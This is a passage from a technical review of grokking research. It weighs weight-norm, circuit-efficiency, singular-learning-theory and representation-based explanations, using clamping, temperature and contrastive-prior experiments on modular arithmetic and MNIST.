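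*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, an earlier paper by the same group, gives more support to the logarithm. Across seven moduli, the predicted and measured delays had a correlation of 0.91. But as the modulus p increased from 53 to 127, the measured delay fell 3.6-fold, while the predicted delay fell only 1.7-fold. Each network trained on half the table, so a larger p also meant more training pairs, which shortens the delay for other reasons.

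A falling norm can't be enough for generalisation. In a homogeneous network, shrinking all the weights equally scales down all the outputs by a common factor, so the predicted answers and the test accuracy don't change. Truong and colleagues therefore require the weight vector to change direction as well. In the six runs where they first examined this, the vector turned about 47° between memorisation and generalisation. The norm settled about four times as fast as the direction, so in these runs the slower step looks like the change of direction, which is the part that can alter the features.

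### The same delay with fixed features

In the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, weight decay alone can produce the delay between memorisation and generalisation. Suppose the correct rule is y = x₁, the only training example is (1, 0) with label 1, and the weights start at (0, 10). The example gives no information about w₂, so the training gradient never changes it, and only weight decay shrinks it.

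With half the squared error as the loss, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the training error falls below 0.1 after 23 steps. On the unseen input (1, 1), the output is still near 11, because w₂ has hardly changed. Each step multiplies w₂ by only 0.999, so the output takes about 4,500 steps to come within 0.1 of the correct answer. Halving λ would roughly double this time, and without weight decay the model would never generalise.

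Ridge regression is linear regression with weight decay. When there are fewer training examples than input dimensions, the weights can always change in some directions without affecting any training output. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that ridge regression trained by gradient descent can grok, with a time to generalise proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the weight decay. The features are the inputs themselves, so the NTK is x · x′ throughout training. The norm explanation is correct for this model, and feature learning cannot explain the grokking because none occurs.

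In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) solves linear models trained with momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one. When weight decay is weak, the delay between memorisation and generalisation is proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), so a momentum of 0.9 makes it ten times shorter. Kim also finds this scaling in a network trained on modular addition. Pracher and colleagues derived the 1/(ηλ) part from a changing kernel, but Kim derives it with a fixed one, so observing this scaling can't show whether a network learned new features.

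The two cases differ in where training ends. A linear model with weight decay ends at a solution that its fixed features allow. It generalises in the example above because the correct rule ignores x₂, so w₂ should shrink to zero. On modular addition with a small training share, shrinking the unused directions can't remove the error that Mohamadi and colleagues' theorem guarantees for the initial kernel, so the network must learn new features as well as train for longer.

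In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) derive how a linear network learns to copy another linear network on Gaussian inputs, and show that the jump in accuracy can be an artefact of how researchers define accuracy. As in Kumar and colleagues' copying experiment, an answer counts as correct if its error is below a chosen threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the errors on new inputs follow a bell curve centred on zero. About 8% of answers count as correct when the standard deviation is 1, 26% when it is 0.3, and 95% when it is 0.05. If the standard deviation halves every 1,000 steps, accuracy rises from 8% to 95% in about 4,300 steps, although the error shrinks at the same relative rate throughout. If the training errors shrink at that rate too but start 20 times smaller, training accuracy reaches 95% about 4,300 steps earlier.

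The same doubt applies to the copying experiment in *Omnigrok*, which uses such a threshold, but not to modular addition, where the test loss also plateaus.

Weight decay isn't essential to these delays either. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) describes a solvable model that groks without regularisation. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) finds grokking in linear models and in Gaussian processes, a family of kernel methods. It also shows that adding irrelevant inputs, which play the role of x₂ above, lengthens the delay.

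Some delays before neural networks generalise are too long for shrinking weights to explain. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained four-layer networks on addition modulo 97 with a learning rate η = 0.03, weight decay λ = 0.0005 and momentum 0.9. GELU networks took an average of 45,600 steps to generalise after fitting their training data. Decay alone would have shrunk the weights more than 900-fold in that time. The norm more likely settled much earlier, at a level where the training gradient balanced the decay. ReLU networks with the same settings took 196,800 steps, so the delay depended strongly on the activation function even when 1/(ηλ) was fixed.

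### Why the generalising solution can be cheaper

An explanation based on the weight norm must also account for why generalising should require smaller weights than memorising. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain this by comparing circuits, the parts of a network that compute its outputs in a particular way. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small weight norm. A logit is the score a network gives an answer before turning the scores into probabilities.

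Increasing the logit for the correct answer always lowers cross-entropy loss, but weight decay penalises the weight norm needed to produce it. Suppose a network contains a memorising circuit and a generalising one, and both fit the training set. If the generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces the same logits with a smaller norm, the network can keep its training logits and lower its norm by relying more on that circuit. The total loss can therefore keep falling after the network has fitted its training data. A long delay before generalisation also requires the network to learn the generalising circuit more slowly than the memorising one.

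Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one correct on every input and the other correct only on the training set. Training adjusted only how strongly each table contributed. At equal strength, the memorising table had twice the norm of the generalising one, but a head start let it grow faster. The generalising table began to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then largely replaced the memorising one. When the generalising table had twice the norm instead, the test loss never fell. When both tables could grow equally fast, generalisation was not delayed.

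The simulation shows that these conditions are enough for grokking, but it assumes the efficiency difference. We can expect one in a real network because the two kinds of circuit respond differently as the training set grows. Suppose we add a new example. A circuit that already gives the right answer doesn't have to change, so the size of its weights stays the same. A memorising circuit usually gives the wrong answer and must change to fit the example. On average this can't make its weights smaller, because training would already have favoured smaller weights that fitted the old examples.

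In the simplest version, each memorised example adds the same amount c to the squared norm, and the generalising circuit costs G whatever the number of examples D. The costs are equal when cD = G, so the critical dataset size is

D_crit = G/c.

If G = 1,000 and c = 1, memorising 300 examples incurs a smaller penalty than generalising, while memorising 3,000 incurs three times the penalty of generalising. Varma and colleagues argue only that the two penalties cross, and give no formula for the crossing point. They also predict that D_crit doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay, because changing the strength multiplies both penalties by the same factor. Strictly, this holds only if the circuits rank the same at every logit size, since stronger decay also makes the logits smaller.

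To measure the weight norm that memorising and generalising require, they trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. Networks trained on random labels could only memorise, and as the training set grew, they needed a larger norm to produce the same logits. Networks that relied almost entirely on the Fourier algorithm needed the same norm at every training set size. Random labels may exaggerate the norm needed for memorising, because a network trained on the true labels can use one stored answer for both (a, b) and (b, a). He and colleagues' network treated the two identically.

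### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

Varma and colleagues used the critical size to predict two effects before looking for them. One, which they call ungrokking, is that test accuracy should fall again if a network that has generalised then trains on fewer than D_crit examples, because memorising becomes more efficient than generalising. They trained networks on the full addition table until the networks generalised, then continued training on part of it. When that part was small enough, test accuracy fell to near zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The drop occurred at almost the same dataset size for every weight decay they tried. They also found ungrokking on many of nine other tasks.

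Ungrokking is the best evidence for the efficiency account. Every example in the smaller training set was already in the larger one, so new data can't have overwritten what the network had learned. Kumar and colleagues' theory explains how a network moves away from its initial features, but not why it would later lose good ones. Tian's theory might explain that loss, because the single-frequency maxima of its energy function can disappear when there are too few training pairs. For p = 113, p log p is about 530 pairs, and partial ungrokking occurred at around 800 to 1,000. The constant multiplying p log p in Tian's condition is unknown, so this rough agreement can't decide between his explanation and the efficiency account.

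The other effect is semi-grokking, a delayed rise to an intermediate test accuracy when the two circuits are about equally efficient. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six clearly semi-grokked. One levelled off at 83% accuracy. In many others, accuracy stayed at an intermediate level for millions of epochs before changing. A network trained on 1,532 pairs reached about 55% accuracy at epoch 8 million and 100% at epoch 18 million, when its norm also dropped suddenly.

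The theory allows semi-grokking but doesn't require it. Suppose a circuit's logits grow as the k-th power of its weights, so that a circuit of strength s has a squared norm proportional to s^(2/k). If two circuits are equally efficient and using one at strength 1 gives a squared norm of 1, using both at strength ½ gives 2 × (½)^(2/k), which is 0.5 for k = 1 and about 1.26 for k = 3. A mixture therefore has a smaller norm than a single circuit when k = 1, but not when k = 3. In a ReLU network without bias terms, k is the number of layers, so this simple model predicts that deeper networks should settle on one circuit. The simulation used k = 1.2, for which a mixture has the smaller norm.

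The two experiments also give different critical sizes. Networks that had already generalised ended at about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs, but a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 pairs to reach the same accuracy. If efficiency alone decided the outcome, the starting point wouldn't matter. Varma and colleagues conclude that D_crit is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

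Efficiency also can't explain the length of the plateau without a theory of why the generalising circuit develops slowly. Varma and colleagues do not answer that question, which the feature-learning theories address. They also acknowledge that their explanation relies on weight decay, although networks can grok without it. They suggest that training itself may favour efficient circuits, which would add to the effect of weight decay.

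The generalising solution can also require a large weight norm. In the model of Gning and Dohmatob, a core feature of size ε needs two weights whose product is 1/ε. For ε = 0.01, the pair with the smallest norm is 10 and 10, which has a squared norm of 200. With 400 examples and 360 noise coordinates, a weight decay of 0.001 prevents the feature from growing. With a decay of 0.0001, the feature reaches about 90% of its full strength and the model groks, as it also does without weight decay.

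Too much weight decay can also prevent generalisation. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, all ten networks trained on addition modulo 97 generalised at each weight decay tested from 0.1 to 1. Only three of ten did at 2, and none at 5. Manir and Rupa likewise describe a narrow useful range. In their clearest example, the settings in which all the GELU networks generalised had weaker decay, but also a higher learning rate and twice as many hidden units, so the example does not isolate the effect of decay.

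### Directions that leave the loss unchanged

The weight norm isn't the only way to measure the cost of a solution. The local learning coefficient measures how quickly the set of nearly optimal weights around a solution shrinks as the allowed loss gets smaller. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many different weights compute the same function. Let V(ε) now be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, and apart from a logarithmic factor,

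V(ε) ∝ ε^ℓ,

where ℓ is the coefficient. For the loss w₁² + w₂², the set is a disc of area πε, so ℓ = 1. If the loss is w₁² and doesn't depend on w₂, the set is a strip of width 2√ε, so ℓ = ½. When all d directions in the space of weights affect the loss in the ordinary quadratic way, ℓ = d/2. A lower value means that more directions leave the loss unchanged or nearly so.

Unlike the norm, ℓ doesn't change when the weights are rescaled in a way that keeps the network's output the same. For example, a network with output vw and target 1 has loss (vw − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output, and ℓ is ½ for both, but their norms are about 1.4 and 10.

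Bayesian statistics gives a reason to prefer solutions with a low coefficient. It assigns a probability to every region of weights, given the training data. If two solutions fit n training examples equally well, the one with the lower coefficient is more probable by a factor that grows roughly as n raised to the difference between their coefficients. With 1,000 examples and a difference of 2, that factor is about a million.

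Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, apply this to networks that learn modular addition with squaring units. Each unit has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights. One direction among these 3p only rescales the incoming weights against the outgoing ones, so each unit contributes 3p − 1 directions that matter. For K distinct units in general position, and as long as K isn't too large,

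ℓ = K(3p − 1)/2.

For p = 97, each distinct unit adds 145 to the coefficient ℓ, so a solution with 200 distinct units has ℓ = 29,000 and one with 50 has ℓ = 7,250. On this view, grokking is a move from a memorising solution with a high ℓ to a generalising one with a lower ℓ. In experiments, estimates of ℓ made from the training data alone tracked the onset of generalisation, which is a practical advantage over measures that need held-out labels.

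The theory ranks solutions but does not predict when training will reach the preferred one. Cullen and colleagues treat timing as a separate question and study it only by experiment. They justify the Bayesian comparison by noting that noisy gradient descent can behave approximately like sampling from the Bayesian distribution. Many grokking experiments, including those of Varma and colleagues, use the whole training set at every step and so lack the noise that comes from training on random batches. For those networks, a lower coefficient may describe the solution that training finds without explaining why training finds it.

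## Experiments that control the weights or the representation directly

During ordinary training, the weight norm often falls as the set of Fourier features grows, which makes it hard to tell which change ends the plateau. To separate their effects, researchers have to force one to change, or prevent it from changing, and see whether the network generalises at a different time or not at all.

### Grokking while the norm rises

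Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic with squared error and no weight decay, and it grokked although its weight norm rose during training. This result, obtained without any intervention, contradicts the version of the weight-norm theory in which a network can generalise only after its norm has fallen. Changing the output scale α could lengthen or remove the delay before generalisation, as in their regression problem.

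*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* lists several more counterexamples. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi also produced grokking with a rising norm and no weight decay. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau produced it with penalties that favour sparse weights (mostly zeros) or low-rank weight matrices (built from a few patterns), and the norm often grew while these networks generalised.

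Lowering a sparsity penalty can raise the norm of the weights. A common sparsity penalty is the sum of the absolute weights. Moving from the weights (3, 4) to (0, 6) lowers this penalty from 7 to 6 but raises the Euclidean norm from 5 to 6.

These results rule out a falling norm as a general requirement for grokking. The norm could still affect when a network generalises, because one that groks with a rising norm might have generalised sooner with a lower one.

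### Holding the norm at a chosen value

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* tests this by clamping the weight norm. After every training step, the clamp multiplies all the weight matrices by the same number to return their total norm to a chosen value. The main experiments used a two-layer network without normalisation, trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 59. Without the clamp, these networks generalised at a norm of about 54.6. After a network had fitted its training data, the clamp held its norm at ρ times that value. Runs with different ρ shared the same initial weights and training pairs.

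The table gives the median number of steps to 90% test accuracy, over 16 random starts, for the lowest and highest learning rates η.

| Norm held (ρ) | Steps at η = 0.001 | Steps at η = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 (0.85) | 1,492 | 587 |
| 54.6 (1.00) | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 (1.15) | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 (1.30) | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks generalised at whatever norm the clamp imposed, so 54.6 is not a threshold they have to reach. It is simply where freely trained networks happen to be when they generalise. But the norm had a large effect on the timing. Between ρ = 0.85 and about 1.25, the time to generalise was roughly proportional to

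e^(7.5ρ).

Holding the norm 10% higher therefore multiplies the time by e^0.75, or about 2.1. Fits for four moduli between 41 and 71 gave similar exponents, from 7.1 to 7.9. When the norm is free to change during training, the delay grows only with the logarithm of the starting norm.

The clamp cancels weight decay almost entirely, because decay shrinks all the weight matrices by the same factor and the clamp scales them back up. Apart from the bias terms, which the clamp leaves alone, only the direction of the weight vector can change, so these networks must generalise by changing that direction. Cross-entropy loss could drive this change. At a fixed norm, a network can lower its training loss further only by favouring the right answers more strongly, and Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient when it does this without a larger norm.

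Rescaling the norm once, without holding it fixed afterwards, had little effect. The norm drifted back, and the time to generalise stayed within about 15% of that of a run without clamping. This is a problem for explanations that rely only on the initial norm, at least for networks trained with strong weight decay.

In *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, Truong (2026) copied networks at step 800, after each had memorised its training pairs, and continued training the copies with the weight norm held at its current value, at 1.15 times that value, or at that value divided by 1.15. The copies of each network started with weights pointing in the same direction, so their features were nearly the same apart from scale. For p = 59, the copies took a median of 7,200 more steps to generalise at the current norm, 24,162 at the higher norm and 1,525 at the lower one. This is the clearest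 evidence that the norm affects the timing of generalisation even when the representation starts out the same.

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* goes further and argues that no weight decay setting can reach the slow, high-norm states. That seems too strong, because the comparison behind it used only weight decays of 1 or more. The same paper reports that networks with a weight decay of 0.3 generalised at a norm of about 63, the same as the clamped networks at ρ = 1.15.

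### Where the law breaks down

At ρ = 1.30, the networks generalised sooner than the exponential predicts. For p = 41, they took 39,000 steps instead of the predicted 100,000. The paper describes this as saturation, meaning the delay grows more slowly at high norms.

Limited numerical precision may explain why the delay seems to grow more slowly than the exponential predicts at high norms. The usual number format keeps about seven significant digits, so a probability very close to 1 can round to exactly 1, and the training example then stops contributing to the gradient. Truong repeated one experiment with about 16 digits. At ρ = 1.25 and p = 59, networks with the usual precision generalised after about 25,000 steps, but the more precise ones had not generalised after 60,000, which is more than twice the delay the exponential predicts. The true delay may therefore well grow faster than the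 exponential at high norms.

Layer normalisation is a clearer exception. It rescales the activations, so doubling the weights just before it leaves the output almost unchanged. In a one-layer transformer with layer normalisation, the total weight norm at generalisation varied with the learning rate and the amount of data. Only the norm of the readout, which comes after the last normalisation, stayed roughly constant. Holding that norm above its usual value delayed generalisation by at most a factor of two. Without layer normalisation, the delay again grew exponentially with the norm, with an exponent of about 15, so a transformer with a 10% higher norm took about 4.7 times as long to generalise.

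### Larger logits

The exception suggests that the norm matters because it affects the size of the outputs. Under cross-entropy loss, the size of the correction from each example depends on how far the probability of the right answer is from 1. With two possible answers, a logit gap of 5 in favour of the right one leaves its probability 0.0067 short of 1, while a gap of 10 leaves it 0.000045 short, about 150 times less. Larger weights can therefore remove most of the training signal without improving the features.

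Truong tested this by dividing the logits by a fixed number, the temperature, before calculating the loss. This can shrink the logits without changing the weight norm, because the temperature isn't a weight. The network in these experiments has three weight matrices in a row, so scaling them all up by 15% should multiply the logits by about 1.15³, or 1.52. A temperature of 1.5 should roughly undo that.

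| Norm held (ρ) | Temperature | Steps, p = 59 | Steps, p = 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 | 3,675 | 1,775 |
| 1.15 | 1 | 12,600 | 6,050 |
| 1.15 | 1.5 | 4,700 | 2,188 |

Most of the extra delay disappeared. Truong estimates that exactly matching the logit size removes 83% of it for p = 59 and 89% for p = 97. The time to fit the training set hardly changed, so the temperature wasn't just speeding up training in general.

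The result fits the idea that leftover training error drives feature learning, since a smaller logit leaves more error. But the link can't be quite so direct, because these networks used AdamW, which largely compensates for small gradients. Saturation may matter more because it changes which examples dominate the gradient than because it shrinks the gradient.

With squared error, the labels fix the size of the outputs, and the temperature had little influence on it. Raising the norm by 15% still slowed these networks by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9, through another mechanism that Truong doesn't identify.

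The explanation is also less well supported for transformers. In one without layer normalisation, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.7 at ρ = 1.15 shortened the time to generalise from 16,112 steps to 3,462. But the logits at generalisation were largest in the comparison run at ρ = 1.00, which took only 1,238 steps. Truong attributes this to erratic logit growth, which makes the size at that moment a poor measure. The temperature clearly affects how quickly this network generalises, but the measurements don't confirm the explanation.

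### The effective learning rate

Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, argue that the important quantity is the effective learning rate, which is the size of each update relative to the weights. When weights are large, a step of a given size changes their direction less. According to *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, they showed that raising the effective learning rate speeds up feature learning.

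The clamp experiments allow a rough test of whether the relative step size alone determines when a network generalises. AdamW's steps are roughly proportional to η, so the relative step is roughly proportional to η divided by the norm. It is about six times as large at ρ = 1.30 and η = 0.008 as at ρ = 1.00 and η = 0.001. The network with the larger relative step took four times as long to generalise, although it should have generalised much sooner if the relative step alone set the timing.

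The effective learning rate may still explain the effects that temperature doesn't. A network with 15% larger weights and a temperature of 1.5 computes nearly the same probabilities as the original, but each training step rotates its weights about 13% less. The effective learning rate is also the more natural explanation in networks with layer normalisation, where the size of most weights affects little else.

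### Imposing a structure on the representation

The opposite experiment is to impose a representation and watch what happens to generalisation. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* does this with an extra loss that pulls the representations of chosen training pairs together and pushes the others apart. For a pair with representation z, scaled to length 1, and another pair from the same group with representation z⁺, the loss is

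−log[exp(z · z⁺/τ) / Σ exp(z · z′/τ)],

where the sum covers all the other training pairs and τ is a constant, here 0.1. It is low when z is much closer to z⁺ than to pairs from other groups. (A linear map, used only for this loss, first reduces the representation to 64 dimensions.)

The network was a one-layer transformer without layer normalisation, trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 97. Howe kept the form of the loss the same and changed only the groups. One version grouped pairs with the same sum, which is the structure the task requires. Another grouped pairs with the same difference, and a third used random groups of the same sizes. *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026) later added two more groupings. One grouped pairs whose numbers fell into the same bands of ten, such as 20–29 and 40–49. The other matched each pair (a, b) only with (b, a).

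| What the extra loss groups together | Runs that generalised within 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 10 of 10 |
| Pairs with the same sum | 22 of 30 |
| Pairs with the same difference | 14 of 15 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 |
| Pairs from the same bands of ten | 1 of 15 |
| Swapped pairs | 15 of 15 |
| Nothing, but with the norm copied from the same-sum runs | 0 of 15 |

It may seem odd that grouping by the wrong rule, the difference, did so little harm. But

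cos(w(a − b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) + sin(wa)sin(wb),

which uses the same products as the formula for cos(w(a + b)), with one sign changed. A network that represents differences therefore needs the same waves in a and b as one that adds. Bands of ten are just as orderly, but they don't suit a network that works with waves. Howe concludes that what matters is whether the imposed structure uses the features of the generalising solution, even if it groups the answers wrongly.

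The extra loss also raised the norm, from about 50 to between 105 and 150 in the same-sum runs. The ordinary networks in the last row had the same starting weights and followed the same norms, but none generalised, so the higher norm can't be what helped the same-sum networks. The exponential law predicts this failure, since even with an exponent of 7.5, doubling the usual norm would multiply the delay by about 1,800. But it doesn't predict that most of the same-sum networks would generalise at such norms.

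Smaller logits can't be the whole reason. Networks trained with random groups also had high norms and, like the same-sum networks, avoided extreme confidence, giving their preferred answers a probability of about 0.6 to 0.7, but they still failed. Since the two losses differed only in their groups, this comparison is strong evidence that the content of the representation matters.

It is weaker evidence about ordinary plateaus. The random grouping was imposed throughout training, so the network had to keep memorising an arbitrary structure while learning addition. When the loss was strongest, the network needed 10,000 to 15,000 epochs to fit the training set. Such a network could fail even if missing structure played no part in the normal delay. The effective sample is also smaller than the number of runs. The 30 same-sum runs, for example, came from ten random starts, each used at three strengths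 of the loss.

### Help early in training

Applying the loss briefly avoids some of these problems. When Howe grouped pairs by their sum for only the first 2,000 epochs, all ten networks generalised, typically 2.7 times sooner than with ordinary training. Applying the loss from epoch 2,000 to 4,000 gave a speed-up of 2.1 times. Applying it throughout gave a speed-up of only 1.25 times, and two of the ten networks didn't finish.

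Most of these networks generalised long after the loss was removed, so the early change must have left them with a better starting point. Pracher and colleagues found much the same when they briefly matched a network's kernel to that of a trained teacher. Howe's loss has the advantage of using only the network's existing training labels.

The loss on swapped pairs relies only on the fact that addition gives the same answer in either order, so it needs no labels. It made networks generalise 2.7 times sooner, even though only 31% of the training pairs had their swapped partner in the training set. It also raised their peak norm to about 103, compared with 57 in ordinary training, which on the norm account alone should have made them generalise later.

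### Changing the representation and the norm together

Using the same-sum loss while also holding the norm down at 45 produced much larger speed-ups. All ten networks generalised, at a median of 8.6 times the speed of ordinary training, and one needed only 850 epochs. At first this looked like a benefit of combining the two interventions.

Howe then found that networks with the norm fixed at 45 and no extra loss were just as fast, so the speed came from the norm rather than the extra loss. The extra loss did help at higher norms. Each additional 10 units of norm multiplied training time by about 31 without it, but added only about 22% with it. Without it, no network finished in time at 20 units above the best value. Below a norm of about 40, networks with the extra loss stalled, while ordinary ones generalised within hundreds of epochs.

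These figures come from three runs at each norm, and 31 is a minimum because some runs did not finish. But they agree with the earlier clamp experiments. Relative to a norm of 45, Howe's slope corresponds to an exponent of about 15.5, very close to the one reported for the other transformer without layer normalisation.

### Changing the shape of the representation

Other interventions change the geometry of the representation without specifying which inputs belong together. Truong and colleagues tried to stop spectral entropy from falling in transformers learning addition modulo 97. At every step, before calculating the loss, they replaced each representation with a mix of 90% itself and 10% another example's. The average time to generalise rose from 14,360 steps to 19,420. When they also rescaled the weights to follow the norm of the ordinary runs, 28 of 30 networks generalised, after an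 average of 22,664 steps.

The norm-matched control makes it unlikely that a change in the norm caused the delay, but it doesn't show that entropy did. If the two representations in each mixture are unrelated, the covariance matrix of the mixtures is about 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 times the original. Multiplying every eigenvalue by 0.82 leaves the normalised entropy unchanged, so the mixing doesn't directly keep the entropy high. It does give the readout noisier inputs, which could slow learning for many reasons, and the entropy may have fallen later because the network learned later. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out such side effects.

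*How to Tame Grokking* does the reverse, using a penalty that pushes the representation into fewer dimensions. The penalty is the sum of the variances in all directions except the few with the most variance. For example, if the variances are 5, 3, 1 and 1 and the top two directions are exempt, the penalty is 2. With this penalty, fully connected networks generalised on modular addition after about 7,000 steps, compared with 362,000 without it, a 52-fold speed-up. That comparison overstates the benefit because the baseline used weak weight decay. With the best weight decay tested, the baseline took 27,200 steps on average, though this varied a lot between runs.

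In transformers, the penalty made generalisation 1.5 to 2 times faster, but it hindered generalisation in wider networks. At a width of 128, only one of five networks generalised with the penalty, compared with all five without it. *How to Tame Grokking* has no control that matches the weight norm. A network can also lower the penalty by shrinking all its activations, without using fewer dimensions, if normalisation doesn't fix their size. In the fully connected networks, exempting 64 of the 128 directions from the penalty worked as well as exempting 16, so strong compression can't be essential.

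Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh (2026), in *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, also found a speed-up, but with a penalty that controls only the length of the activation vector h:

(1/d)(‖h‖ − √d)²,

where d is the number of units. On addition modulo 97, their fully connected networks generalised after 2,460 epochs, compared with 15,540 with strong weight decay. In transformers the gain was about 1.5 times. Effective rank was higher with the penalty than with weight decay, 443 compared with 402 out of a possible 512. So generalisation can come sooner without the representation being squeezed into fewer dimensions.

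Limiting the length of the activations also restrains the logits, which may be why the penalty works. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* notes that Tiwari and colleagues can't determine which of several related mechanisms is responsible. Holding the weight norm fixed while varying the temperature, as Truong did, would help identify the mechanism.

### Does the representation decide whether, and the norm when?

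One way to reconcile these results is to suppose that the representation determines whether a network generalises, and the norm affects only when it does so. The clamped networks fit this explanation well, because they generalised over a wide range of norms but at very different times. Howe's groupings fit too, because random groups prevented generalisation at norms where the same-sum groups usually allowed it.

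Several results don't fit the view that the norm affects only when a network generalises and the representation affects only whether it does. Changing the representation also changed the timing in the experiments with swapped pairs and with 2,000 early epochs of grouping. And the norm sometimes appeared to decide whether a network generalised. All 15 networks with copied norms failed to generalise. Networks learning addition modulo 31 also failed when the clamp held them at ρ = 0.85, although the exponential relationship implies that they would generalise quickly there. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* suggests that there is a minimum norm below which a network can't form the solution efficiently.

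In experiments with a time limit, it is also hard to tell whether a network would never generalise or just needs more time. The same paper first reported that high norms prevented generalisation, but extending the runs from 20,000 steps to 30,000 showed that they only delayed it. Some of Howe's failed runs were still improving at the end, including a same-sum network with 28% test accuracy. A few of the networks grouped by bands of ten had also made substantial progress. Some entries in the table might change with a longer limit.

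The effect of the weight norm also depends on what else is shaping the representation. Ten extra units of norm can increase the time to generalisation by a factor of 31 or by only 22%. A plausible explanation is that a high norm weakens the training signal that would otherwise improve the features, and that a suitable extra loss replaces some of that signal.

One of Tiwari and colleagues' baselines fits neither version easily. With very weak weight decay, the network met their criterion for Fourier structure at epoch 34,200, yet its final test accuracy was 1.7%. If the criterion is reliable, a network can acquire much of the right structure and still fail to generalise, perhaps because memorisation continues to dominate its outputs.

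Nearly all of this evidence comes from small networks trained on modular arithmetic. Much of it comes from two sources that aren't fully independent, since Truong commented on Howe's draft and suggested the same-difference control. Howe also repeated the main comparison on modular multiplication. All five ordinary networks generalised, as did four of the five with the correct groups, but none of the five with random groups did.

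*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* found that the pattern held only in part on sparse parity. The norm at generalisation again depended on weight decay and hardly at all on the learning rate, but it also varied with the amount of data. Holding the norm high slowed these networks no more than weak weight decay did. Howe's parity networks could not be used to test the effect of structure on the delay, because they generalised immediately.

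## Image, text and language models

Tests of these explanations on natural data mostly reuse the MNIST experiment from *Omnigrok*, in which enlarged initial weights produce the delay. Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, trained the same kind of network on 1,000 images, starting from weights eight times their usual size. It grokked while its weight norm fell. Golechha then changed the loss L to reward larger weights:

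L′ = L − δ Σ w².

With δ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, the norm kept rising and the network still grokked. Such a small δ can matter because AdamW largely compensates for small gradients. With default settings, once the training gradient has almost vanished, the extra term makes each weight grow by about 0.004% per step, while weight decay shrinks it by 0.001%.

Grokking therefore doesn't require a falling norm on MNIST, just as it doesn't on modular addition. Golechha also concludes that the norm doesn't cause grokking, but the experiment can't establish this without comparing the timing at different fixed norms. On a second dataset, IMDb film reviews, the norm fell as the network generalised, so that run isn't evidence against a role for the norm. Chou and colleagues found that enlarged initial weights first damage the representation on MNIST, so part of the late rise in accuracy may be recovery from that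 damage.

### Three alternatives to the norm

Golechha proposes three other progress measures, but only activation sparsity describes the representation directly. Activation sparsity, the share of a layer's activations below a threshold, levelled off just before test accuracy rose.

Absolute weight entropy uses only a layer's weights:

H = −Σ |w| log |w|.

The entropy H of the absolute weights fell sharply during generalisation, whether the weight norm was rising or falling. Golechha interprets this as the weights becoming concentrated on a few important connections. But the absolute weights don't add up to 1, so H also depends on their overall size. For four weights of 0.3, H is 1.44. Doubling the weights lowers it to 1.23, and halving them lowers it to 1.14. A change in the norm in either direction can therefore lower the entropy even if the relative sizes of the weights stay the same.

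Golechha measures approximate local circuit complexity by setting a random 10% of a layer's weights to zero and calculating how much the output probabilities change. If p and p′ are the probabilities before and after, the measure is the sum of p log(p/p′) over all answers and examples. It reflects how sensitive the whole network is to its weights, but gives little information about which features the network has. The measure fell as the network generalised. Training with dropout removed the delay between memorisation and generalisation.

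Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, continued the MNIST experiment for 10 million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked at around 1 million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. Golechha's measures tracked the first rise but did not detect the collapse. Prakash and Martin's main sign of the collapse can be computed from the weights alone. They shuffle the entries of each weight matrix W, then count the eigenvalues of WᵀW that are far larger than random entries would give. This count rose as test accuracy fell. A secondary, weaker sign is the exponent of a power law fitted to the largest eigenvalues of WᵀW without shuffling. The exponent averaged 4.0 before the network generalised, 2.9 at peak accuracy and 1.1 after the collapse. The ideal value in their theory is 2, which the peak value matches only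 approximately.

### Rank in deeper networks

In *Deep Grokking*, Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024) trained networks of 4, 8 and 12 layers on MNIST, starting some runs from weights eight times their usual size. They measured each layer's feature rank, the number of directions in which its activations varied by more than a small tolerance, and trained a linear probe on each layer.

When the 12-layer network was trained on a small dataset, the ranks began to fall at about the time test accuracy began to rise. Probe accuracy rose in every layer at the same time, so the late improvement wasn't confined to the readout. Zheng and colleagues had used manifold capacity to find a similar late improvement in image classifiers.

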